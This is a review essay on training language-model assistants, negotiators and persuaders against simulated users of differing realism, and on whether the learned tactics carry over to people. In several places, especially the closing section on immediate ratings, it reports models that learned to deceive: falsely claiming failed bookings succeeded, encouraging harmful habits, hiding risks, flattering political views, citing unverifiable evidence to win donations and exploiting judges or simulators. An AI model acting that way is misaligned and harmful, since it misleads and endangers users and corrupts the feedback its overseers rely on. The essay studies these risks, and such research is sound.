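Research on Diplomacy has since turned to more general language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to choose moves, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play and negotiate. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that language models negotiate differently from people, but that fine-tuning on messages from human games makes their tactics more similar. Such fine-tuning can make training partners more realistic, though partners with similar tactics may still not react to a lie as people do.

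Cicero's model of the game can also help protect people. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth to detect proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

Other researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to bargain. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models became more selective about what they gave away. When dividing supplies such as food, the model conceded too much in 13.6% of games, down from 17.3%.

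*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer and then tested it on simulated sellers who begged or insulted it. With the insulting seller, the buyer scored 0.501 on a measure of deal quality, compared with 0.139 for the most capable general models. This suggests that training can make a negotiator harder to manipulate. But the paper created these sellers by changing the simulated seller's instructions, so the result is weak evidence that the buyer's resistance would transfer to a different simulator. Human sellers might also apply pressure in ways the buyer has never encountered.

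No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a negotiator on simulated partners and then tested it on people. *PieArena* (2026) tested AI negotiators on people, but without that training. Students in a negotiation course bargained with AI buyers in 89 completed sessions and reached a deal in 92% of them. The buyers were language models, some with extra planning software, and none had trained against simulated sellers.

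## Assistants trained against simulated users of differing realism

Suh and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of an ordinary assistant with simulated users of differing realism, then tested two of the copies on people. They changed only the simulated user and kept the scoring and training method the same. They rewarded helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't test manipulation, but it is still the most direct evidence on whether behaviour learned from a more human-like partner works better on people in conversation.

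### The four simulated users

Suh and colleagues built three role-played simulators of increasing realism and one fine-tuned simulator:

| Simulated user | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | Invented | An assistant model acts as a typical user |
| Role-play with real openings | Copied from a real conversation | The same |
| Role-play with personas | Copied from a real conversation | The same, but with a randomly chosen persona, such as someone impatient or someone who makes many typos |
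| Fine-tuned | Copied from a real conversation | A model trained on real users' messages predicts what the person would write |

All four simulators used a 14-billion-parameter model and received a short summary of what a real person had wanted from a chatbot. The fine-tuned one learned from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

Each simulated user trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter assistant that is small by current standards. Two judge models scored the assistant in conversations of up to five exchanges, based on whether it addressed the user's request, gave useful information and was clear. Each training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

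Suh and colleagues used the same persona for all five conversations in a group because the training method grades each conversation against the others. If the personas differed, an assistant could get a low grade for a good reply because its user was impatient.

### What people preferred

The researchers recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an assistant's help. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. Ties counted as half a win.

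The assistant trained with the simple role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training made no detectable difference to people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-play, and both confidence intervals were above 50%.

These gains are modest, but they came from changing only the training partner. Participants often described the better assistant as personal and attentive to context, and the other as stiff and too reliant on bullet points. Some found the better assistant's responses too long or too literary.

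The human study didn't include the assistants trained on the two intermediate role-plays. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the simple role-play also used invented opening messages. Some of the advantage with people may have come from training on requests that real users make, rather than from more realistic reactions to the assistant's replies.

### Swapping the simulated users

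Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with each of five simulated users, including a second fine-tuned user trained on WildChat conversations that were not used to train the first. The table shows results for three of the five, with the judges' scores converted to a scale of 100. Each column after the first two shows one assistant, labelled by its training partner.

| Tested with | Starting assistant | Simple role-play | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
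|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because cooperative simulated users make any assistant look better. In the first row, the four trained assistants are within 1.1 points of each other, so a developer who tested only with the simple role-play would have thought all four training partners were equally good.

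The score of the assistant trained with the simple role-play rose from 68.5 to 88.5 with its training partner, a gain of 20 points. With the fine-tuned user, it rose from 60.9 to 72.9, a gain of 12, so about 0.6 of the gain transferred. The best assistant reached 82.5.

The same row roughly shows which improvements mattered. Of the 9.6 points between the worst and best trained assistants, real opening messages account for 5.3, personas for 2.1 and fine-tuning for 2.2. But in the row for the second fine-tuned user, which no assistant had encountered, fine-tuning accounts for 6.0 of 9.8 points and real openings for only 1.7. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but its share of the benefit depends heavily on the test.

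The second fine-tuned user was trained with the same method and on the same collection of conversations as the first, so the assistant trained with the first had an advantage.

With the fine-tuned user, the gap also grew during the conversation. Both the assistant trained with that user and the one trained on role-play with real openings scored lower in later turns, but the role-play-trained assistant declined much faster. With the role-played user, the gap stayed about the same, because that user's tidy follow-up messages were no harder than its first ones.

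### Which improvements helped

Making the role-playing model larger brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues tested this with WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations in which judge models check whether a reply meets a list of requirements:

| Training partner | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-play with personas, original 14B model | 57.7% |
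| Role-play with personas, newer 14B model | 57.5% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B model | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8% |

In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the 32B role-playing user beat the one trained with the original role-playing user 52.3% of the time, a margin that could be due to chance. The assistant trained with the 32B fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the 14B version 56.8% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more representative of people, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human data.

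Training with a poor simulated user can be worse than training with none. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant on single replies to real transcripts, without a simulated user. On WildBench, it beat all three of the assistants trained with role-playing users that it was compared with, winning 57% to 63% of the time, and roughly tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. It had an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to fixed conversations. In whole simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher.

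Simulators trained better assistants when they ended conversations at the right time and wrote messages that were human-like in length and close in meaning to what the person actually wrote next. Human-like capitalisation and word length made no apparent difference. The role-played users almost never ended a conversation, which is one of several ways such users are too cooperative.

A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for fine-tuned simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with smaller simulated users and tested it on WildBench. The assistant met 28.8% of requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played user, and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. When Suh and colleagues trained the same starting model, it met 37.8% with the role-play that used real openings and 42.9% with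 the fine-tuned user. The results probably differ partly because the later experiment used only three exchanges, which gave the role-played user's oddities less time to matter. The later experiment didn't test the assistants on people.

### Realism, variety and difficulty

The fine-tuned user is more human-like than a role-played one, but it is also more varied, and variety alone could explain some of the benefit. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor transfer to the narrow range of responses that a single language model tends to give. Training against a group of simulators that learned alongside the assistant raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14%, and the paper reports a similar gain with people.

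*LOGIGEN* (2026) varied only the randomness of a simulated user's replies. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards, and earned them faster, but became worse at the actual task. This is a simulator exploit in the sense used here. The remedy was to make the user's replies less predictable, which doesn't necessarily make them more human-like. An experiment on manipulation would therefore need a control partner whose replies are as varied as the human-like partner's but less realistic.

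Greater difficulty does not seem to be enough. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer service and booking agents with simulated users, but replaced some sentences in the users' replies with "inaudible" before the agent saw them. The simulated user continued as if the agent had received the full reply. Real customers do leave things out, so one might expect this training to help with customers who are hard to follow.

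Training with incomplete replies didn't improve success by more than chance would explain. When about 40% of the user's sentences were missing in the test, the larger customer service agent succeeded 41.2% of the time after training with complete replies and 39.2% after training with replies missing sentences at the same rate. On booking tasks, the rates were 74.6% and 74.8%. Telling an agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often but hardly changed its success rate.

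Changing the training method made the difficult users more useful. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep a note of what it needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap, then used these notes to work out which individual replies had helped. The smaller booking agent's success with incomplete replies rose from 72.0% to 76.8%. All the tests used simulated users.

This matters for both arguments because each assumes that training finds the behaviour a simulated user rewards. If a more realistic simulator produced no more manipulation, researchers would need to check whether an assistant could learn the relevant skills at all with their training method.

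### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Suh and colleagues' results partly support using cross-simulator tests in place of tests on people, which are expensive. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user ranked first both with people and with every simulated user in the cross-simulator test. *SimulatorArena*, which uses 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, also found that simulated users given profiles of real people agreed closely with human judgements of assistants. In Phan and colleagues' panel, agents trained with their human-based simulator did better under all nine unfamiliar simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5.

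However, the same cross-simulator test would have misled a developer about the assistant trained with the simple role-play. That assistant gained about 12 points with both fine-tuned users, yet people liked it no better than the starting assistant. The results may differ partly because participants chose between replies to writing tasks, while the simulated users had a wider range of requests. Another possible cause is that language models scored the simulated conversations. Changing the simulated user would not remove a habit that raises those scores but that people don't like.

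Absolute scores are even less reliable. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gave several models the same personas and instructions and found that some were far stricter users than others. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the untrained agents' acceptance rate was close to zero. Training improved the agents with every simulator, so the direction of the result was more dependable than its size. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

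Which agent does better can also change during training, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions by testing at different times. In a small exploratory comparison, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better than the other with the simulated user it had trained with. After eight passes, each did worse than the other with that user.

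A correct average can also hide large errors about individuals, which is a particular problem for persuasion. *DiPS* (2026) tested agents that urged residents to evacuate, first on simulated residents and then on people playing the same characters. Overall acceptance was similar, but for two of the characters, the methods that worked easily in simulation were substantially less effective with people than a third method. The simulation would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a tactic for either of them.

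Checking the simulated users before training may not solve this, because the usual checks miss important failures. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) degraded a simulated user in ten ways and tested whether three existing sets of quality measures detected the problems. Each set detected only five or six. None detected when the user favoured a particular agent, and their combined scores were higher for users instructed to accept broken work.

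Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose alternative measures, which detected all ten problems. But among the six simulators they compared, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users. A simulator can be good enough for choosing the more capable assistant but unsuitable for measuring how easily people are misled.

A cross-simulator test of manipulation can therefore make a false claim look either more effective or less harmful than it would be with people.

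### From helpfulness to manipulation

Suh and colleagues' results favour the first part of the transfer argument. People noticed the improvements from training with a more human-like partner, whereas those from training with a crude partner appeared largely in simulation. If realism has the same effect when the reward is a sale, both honest and dishonest sales tactics should also carry over better to people.

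That assumption is doubtful, because skill at giving good answers may not transfer in the same way as skill at changing minds. *TRACER* (2026), which tests models on simulated marketing customers, finds that the quality of a model's replies correlates poorly with its persuasiveness. An assistant could learn to write much better blog posts from a fine-tuned simulated user without becoming any better at selling.

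The more realistic partner produced an assistant that people preferred, which supporters of the honesty argument can cite. This partner, a fine-tuned simulated user, withheld information and wrote ambiguous requests, so the assistant had to work out what the user wanted. But it never punished deception. Its conversations ended after at most five exchanges, and it had no chance to discover that earlier advice was wrong.

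The study also can't show that the preferred assistant was more honest, because Suh and colleagues measured neither deception nor how users fared later. People may prefer a reply because it flatters them. Someone writing a personal statement might choose a draft with a moving story of hardship, even if the assistant invented it. The participants' preferences are good evidence that the training affected people, but weaker evidence that it benefited them.

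The training reward gave the assistant little reason to manipulate the simulated user, because judges scored its replies and persuading the user to believe or buy something earned nothing extra. The assistant could still learn to impress the judges with confident but wrong replies. Suh and colleagues recognise that an assistant might learn to exploit its judges, so they used different judges in training and testing to help detect this.

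In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a simulated user privately rates each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5, and those ratings can replace an outside judge as the training reward. This is a step towards a reward that the assistant could earn through manipulation. The assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of WildBench requirements, about the same as with a judge, and training took less than half the computation.

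The same paper limits the simulated user's private thoughts to what a real user could notice, such as whether the reply followed the instructions. This makes the ratings more realistic, but a false answer may earn full marks if an ordinary user couldn't detect the mistake. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that when simulated users agree with a model's errors, the model can learn to win their approval instead of doing the task well. Neither paper measures whether its trained assistant deceives people.

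### The change that would make it a direct test

Suh and colleagues' experiment would directly test the transfer argument if it based the reward on the simulated user's decision instead of the judged quality of the replies. For instance, each simulated user could choose between two espresso machines, and the assistant would score 1 if the user chose the machine the researchers had picked at random and 0 otherwise. The assistant would then earn the same reward whether it persuaded the user with good reasons or invented ones. The four simulated users, the starting assistant and the training method could stay the same.

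The trained assistants would then try to influence real people making the same choice. Researchers would count the false claims in the assistants' messages and remove them from the messages some participants receive. If the transfer argument is right, this removal would most reduce the influence of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, whereas that assistant would rely less on false claims if the honesty argument is right.

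The human part would need a different format, because when participants see two assistants side by side, one reply can expose a false claim in the other, which makes lying harder. Each participant would also make only one final choice, instead of five or more. If one assistant persuaded about half of its participants and another persuaded seven percentage points more, each assistant would need around 400 participants for the gap to be twice its standard error. Measuring the effect of removing false claims would require more groups of similar size.

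The fine-tuned user might also need replacing, since Suh and colleagues doubt that it would work for more specialised conversations without suitable human data. To respond realistically to a sales pitch, it would have to be trained on the responses of people who had received one, including those who refused.

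## Persuaders trained against simulated targets of differing realism

Suh and colleagues trained assistants to be helpful, but other researchers have trained language models to change simulated people's minds. Phan and colleagues, at Meta, come closest to comparing crude and realistic partners for this purpose. They trained one copy of an agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with MIMESIS, a simulated user designed to behave more like a person. Persuasion was one of the training tasks. They tested both copies on simulated users that neither had encountered, but not on people.

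### The more realistic partner

MIMESIS has 9 billion parameters and learned its role in three stages:

1. It learned to predict a user's next message from the conversation so far, using 21.2 million examples from 62 datasets.
2. It then learned from 2,155 conversations that included the users' own reasons and reactions. This taught it to write a private thought before each message, which the agent doesn't see.
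3. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for playing people well in 24 tasks. In one of these, a customer support exercise, it usually had to show one of 13 awkward habits, such as withholding information, adding requirements halfway through, or leaving before the agent had solved the problem.

The 13 habits come from the same 2,155 conversations. GPT-5.6 read them and flagged where users were being difficult. The most common, at 41% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. None involves noticing a lie or resisting a sales tactic.

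On τ-bench, the customer service test, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the customer. With MIMESIS as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 6.9 percentage points across levels of difficulty, less than the 8.1-point difference between two groups of people. This is good evidence that MIMESIS responds realistically, at least when the agent is trying to help. Its wording is less convincing, because a judge model could tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

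The 63.6% figure warrants some caution because it is identical to the rate in the earlier τ-bench study, whose agent was the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

### Persuasion scores with unfamiliar targets

In the persuasion task, the simulated user holds a position on a statement, for example that anti-ageing therapies should be available even if they are expensive. The agent argues against that position. After each message, the user chooses a stance on a seven-step scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and the agent's reward depends on how far the stance moves.

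The table shows the agent's persuasion scores with eight simulated users that played no part in its training. The first four are general models, and the other four are models trained to simulate people. The last row gives column averages, which Phan and colleagues don't calculate. The table leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the role on all 672 turns, so every agent scored zero with it.

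| Target in the test | No training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS plus coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
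| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| **Average** | **44.0** | **34.6** | **43.7** | **45.0** |

The agent that trained with MIMESIS was more persuasive than the one that trained with GPT-5.5 in all eight cases, by nine points on average. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all eight cases compare the same two trained agents, so one bad training run would affect every result.

Compared with no training, training with GPT-5.5 made the agent less persuasive with every target, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5's successor. Training with MIMESIS, the realistic partner, left average persuasiveness almost unchanged; the agent improved with four targets, got worse with three and stayed the same with one. These results fit the transfer argument's claim that crude partners teach tactics that fail elsewhere, but they don't support its claim that realistic partners teach tactics that succeed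 elsewhere.

One possible reason is that the agent got better at other tasks at the expense of persuasion. Its training also covered tasks such as planning trips and solving puzzles, and its scores on most of these rose. Another possible reason is that it learned to persuade GPT-5.5, but in ways that did not work on other targets. Telling these explanations apart would require the agent's persuasion scores with its own training partner before and after training, but the published scores cover only unfamiliar targets.

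### Coaching from private thoughts

Phan and colleagues also tried to get more out of MIMESIS by using its private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the agent's reply, what the simulated user thought of it, and what the user wrote next. The coach then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent that can see this note works out how likely it would have been to write each word of the original reply. If a word's probability is $p$ without the note and $q$ with it, training reinforces the word with weight

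$$g = \frac{q^5}{p^5 + q^5}$$

The weight is 0.88 if the note raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, and 0.12 if it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.2. After training, the agent works without notes.

In one conversation, the agent had instructions to argue against making companies disclose climate information, but it kept giving reasons in favour. The user, who already supported disclosure, agreed, but complained of repetition in its private thoughts. The coach suggested acknowledging the value of transparency and then asking whether transparency really needed a law.

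Coaching raised the persuasion score with four of the eight targets and lowered it with the other four. The coached agent scored highest of the four agents with GPT-5.6 as the target but lowest with Claude Sonnet 5, where it scored about half as much as the untrained agent. A developer who tested with only one of these two targets could conclude that coaching helps or that it hurts, depending on the target. The notes may have taught the agent what works on MIMESIS in particular, although that wouldn't explain the large gains with some of the other targets.

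Phan and colleagues warn that transfer to people remains untested. This warning is especially important because the same coached agent's scores in the table range from 9.5 to 68.7 depending on the target, so at most a few of these targets can resemble people.

### When repetition is enough

An ordinary language model can be a very poor substitute for a person in a persuasion task. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tests a persuader that offers no arguments and only states, in each of its four turns, that the proposition is true or that it is false.

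They ranked this trivial persuader alongside five capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by how far each moved a target's beliefs. The trivial persuader came second of the six with an ordinary role-played target, and first with a target whose instructions also described how its beliefs were connected.

In one case, the simulated person was almost certain that governments should not have the right to censor the internet. Four messages from GPT-5 left its belief that they should at about 3%, while the trivial persuader raised it to 92%.

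A persuader that trained against such a target could learn to repeat itself, a real version of the trick phrase in the espresso example. Its reward would also depend heavily on which side it had to argue. The target with connected beliefs moved 92 percentage points when the persuader argued for restoring felons' right to vote, but not at all when it argued against.

### A target with explicit beliefs

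Moore and colleagues built another target in which the language model doesn't determine how persuaded the target is. The target's beliefs are stored in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with probabilities that depend on one another. For example, someone's belief that social media are making people stupid may depend on whether they believe that short videos reduce attention spans. The 27 networks contain an average of about 3.5 such supporting beliefs each.

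The target handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. For each claim, it notes which beliefs the claim concerns, whether it supports the persuader's goal, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed rule moves the probabilities of those beliefs. The movement is larger if the claim is more relevant and if its style suits this simulated person, who may respond to logic, emotion or authority.
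3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

Suppose the simulated person thinks there is a 70% chance that social media make people stupid if short videos reduce attention spans, and a 20% chance if they don't. If the person gives the claim about attention spans a probability of 0.4, the overall belief is

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

A good argument that raises 0.4 to 0.6 raises the overall belief to 0.50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a possible reason the trivial persuader came last of the six with this target. Repeating the conclusion doesn't address attention spans or any other supporting belief.

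Moore and colleagues compared the targets with people who had discussed the same kinds of propositions with GPT-5 and rated their own belief after each of its messages. About half of the people barely changed their ratings. The others tended to shift early and then return part of the way to their original rating. A judge model scored how human each conversation and its belief ratings looked. The Bayesian network scored 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the two ordinary targets about 65 and 64.

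A stricter test found almost no difference. For a single proposition, 76 people reported their supporting beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers started each simulator from one person's initial beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of another person who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both ordinary targets. Using a real person's final beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151, because people who start from similar beliefs can end up with different ones.

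The network therefore removes an absurd weakness, but there is little evidence that it predicts what will persuade a particular person. One of its three personality types responds only to appeals to authority, but in the human conversations, more appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. That finding comes from only 32 conversations, although Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 older ones.

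Nobody appears to have trained a persuader against this target. Moore and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether persuaders that look strong in simulation also persuade people. They warn that an inaccurate simulator can favour the wrong strategies, and that an accurate one could help someone optimise manipulation.

### Training with several kinds of reasoner

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained persuaders against targets whose beliefs follow explicit rules. A small language model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and GPT-5-mini plays the court. The prosecutor presents evidence over three rounds, and its reward is the increase in the court's belief that the defendant is guilty, regardless of whether the defendant committed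 the crime. This belief starts at 0.5, so the highest possible reward is 0.5.

Some courts have instructions to follow Bayes's rule, the mathematically correct way to update a belief. Others have instructions to depart from it in ways that psychologists and economists have observed in people. One common model of such departures, by the economist David Grether, is

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

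The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, this is Bayes's rule. Suppose the ratio is 4 and the court starts at 50%:

| How the court updates | Belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 80% |
| Overreacts to evidence ($\beta = 2$) | 94% |
| Underreacts to evidence ($\beta = 0.5$) | 67% |
| Moves only halfway from its old belief | 65% |

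Another rule makes the court react more strongly when the evidence forms a connected story. Five pieces of evidence allow 20 possible causal links, counting each direction separately. In the mildest version of the rule that Cheng and colleagues use in training, a court that sees ten of these links applies a $\beta$ of 2 instead of 1. A prosecutor who gets the court to see them could therefore raise its belief from 80% to 94% without any new evidence. Giving the court this realistic human bias rewards the prosecutor for telling a good story.

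Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of each prosecutor with only Bayesian courts and another with a random mixture of rules. They first tested both on a similar mixture. For a second test, they estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from real verdicts in 446 court sessions and gave these values to GPT-5-mini. The table shows the average increase in the court's belief:

| Prosecutor | Mixed courts, Bayesian training | Mixed courts, mixed training | Courts fitted to verdicts, Bayesian training | Courts fitted to verdicts, mixed training |
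|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

The first test favours the prosecutors with mixed training because they had practised on almost the same courts. The second is more informative. Llama and Qwen gained a great deal from mixed training, while Mistral did slightly worse. The Llama and Qwen results are among the clearer evidence that a persuader does better against human-like reasoning after training with partners that reason imperfectly.

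But the courts in the second test were still GPT-5-mini following instructions. They also all used Grether's model, which was in the mixture but not in the Bayesian training. As with fine-tuned simulated users, the benefit could come from variety instead of realism.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the prosecutors improved by emphasising causal links, anticipating counterarguments and using weak evidence more carefully. Anticipating counterarguments is ordinary good advocacy. Emphasising causal links may help a court understand a case, or it may make unrelated facts look connected.

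The choice of target also affects safety tests. In a game where one model tries to talk another into giving it money, Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to Bayesian targets but often succeeded with some of the others. A developer who tested it only on these rational targets would have underestimated the danger.

### Transfer between language models

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader against one language model and tested it on two others. Their target, based on Qwen3-14B, has a hidden reason for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. They instructed it to end the conversation if the persuader keeps repeating itself or applies pressure without saying anything new.

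Their training method, PROBE-RPO, gives the persuader feedback throughout the conversation. After each of the target's replies, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the target three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results is the target's belief $B_t$, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward for turn $t$ is

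$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

A message that moves the belief from −0.4 to 0.6 therefore earns 0.5. At the end, the persuader receives 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for indecision, and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the quality of the persuader's strategy.

On 120 new scenarios, full acceptance was 5.0% before training and 52.5% after it. Training without the yes-or-no questions reached 35.8%. Liu and colleagues then used 60 of the scenarios to test the persuader on unfamiliar targets:

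| Target | Trained persuader | Best of three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (training partner) | 51.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 28.3% |

The other models in the last column are Luna, Haiku and Qwen3-14B, none of which had this training. The 4-billion-parameter persuader beat all of them with every target, so it had learned more than Qwen3-14B's quirks. But the three targets had the same instructions, including the procedure for deciding when to accept. The persuader could have learned to exploit that procedure, and changing the target's language model wouldn't reveal this. Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on people.

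An earlier project, *ToMAP* (2025), trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader with help from programs that predict a target's objections and attitude. It also reported gains with several language models as targets, which is a cross-simulator test.

The persuader that Liu and colleagues trained asked a question in about 80% of its opening messages. It then gave details of a plan and asked for a commitment. Under the honesty argument, training against a target that dislikes pressure should produce this pattern. But the pattern can't be attributed to the target's realism, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a persuader against a target that tolerates pressure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar pattern without the training.

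A persuader can also make a simulated person feel more open without getting them to agree. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the belief reward, the persuader moved the target's belief just as far, but the best version won full acceptance in only 30.0% of conversations. Later in that run, acceptance rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on new scenarios, so a developer who watched only the training score would have thought the persuader was improving.

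### Targets that can't check a claim

These targets penalize repetition, pressure or irrelevance, but they have few ways to detect that a specific claim is false. In the scenarios that Liu and colleagues use, the target should give up an objection when the persuader offers sound reasoning or concrete evidence, but it can't look up the evidence. Practical details, such as who will do what and by when, increased the chance of acceptance more than any other kind of content. In one example, a laboratory manager's offer of a 30-day trial with no forms or committees earned most of the belief reward in the conversation, and it would have earned the same even if the manager had no power to make it.

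The Bayesian network has a similar gap, because how far a claim shifts its beliefs depends on the claim's relevance and style, not its truth. An invented study about attention spans could therefore shift those beliefs as much as a real one, unless the language model that splits up the message discounts it.

A target that follows Bayes's rule can still be manipulated, because it has to judge whether the evidence it is offered exists before it can weigh it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' safety tests, a persuader based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B cited a charity watchdog's report, a matching donation and a deadline. The simulated donor, which had instructions to update rationally, gave $20 and then raised it to $30. In the last round it noted that some scepticism about manipulation is always wise, but it still gave the $30.

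More realistic responses can make this problem worse. Phan and colleagues give an example in which an assistant falsely tells someone learning English that it has added missing commas to two sentences. The real learner thanked the assistant, and so did MIMESIS, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all questioned the corrections. MIMESIS simulated that learner better, but training with it would have given an assistant less incentive to tell the truth.

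Neither Phan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how often their trained persuaders made false claims, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the persuaders got better at honest argument or at deception.

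## Simulated users who do and do not see the consequences of bad advice

The simulated targets in those persuasion experiments gave their verdict before they could learn whether the persuader had told the truth, and that timing strongly affects what a model learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants with simulated users who rated advice as soon as they received it, and the assistants learned to deceive users and encourage harmful choices. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed simulated customers the outcome of a purchase before asking them to rate the advice. This made the assistant much more honest, and people who used it made better choices.

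### Training on immediate ratings

Williams and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from its users. They built four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking system always fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
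| Risky choices | Asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings and lasted only one or two exchanges. A role-played simulator rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability $p(k)$ that the simulator gave to each:

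$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

A reply with a 60% chance of a rating of 8 and a 40% chance of a 3 therefore scored 6. In each round, the training program reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, as if users had given them a thumbs up, and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct behaved appropriately apart from some bad advice about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and kept getting more extreme. In one version of the therapy setting, harmful replies to vulnerable users reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Models of up to 27 billion parameters from another developer showed the same pattern.

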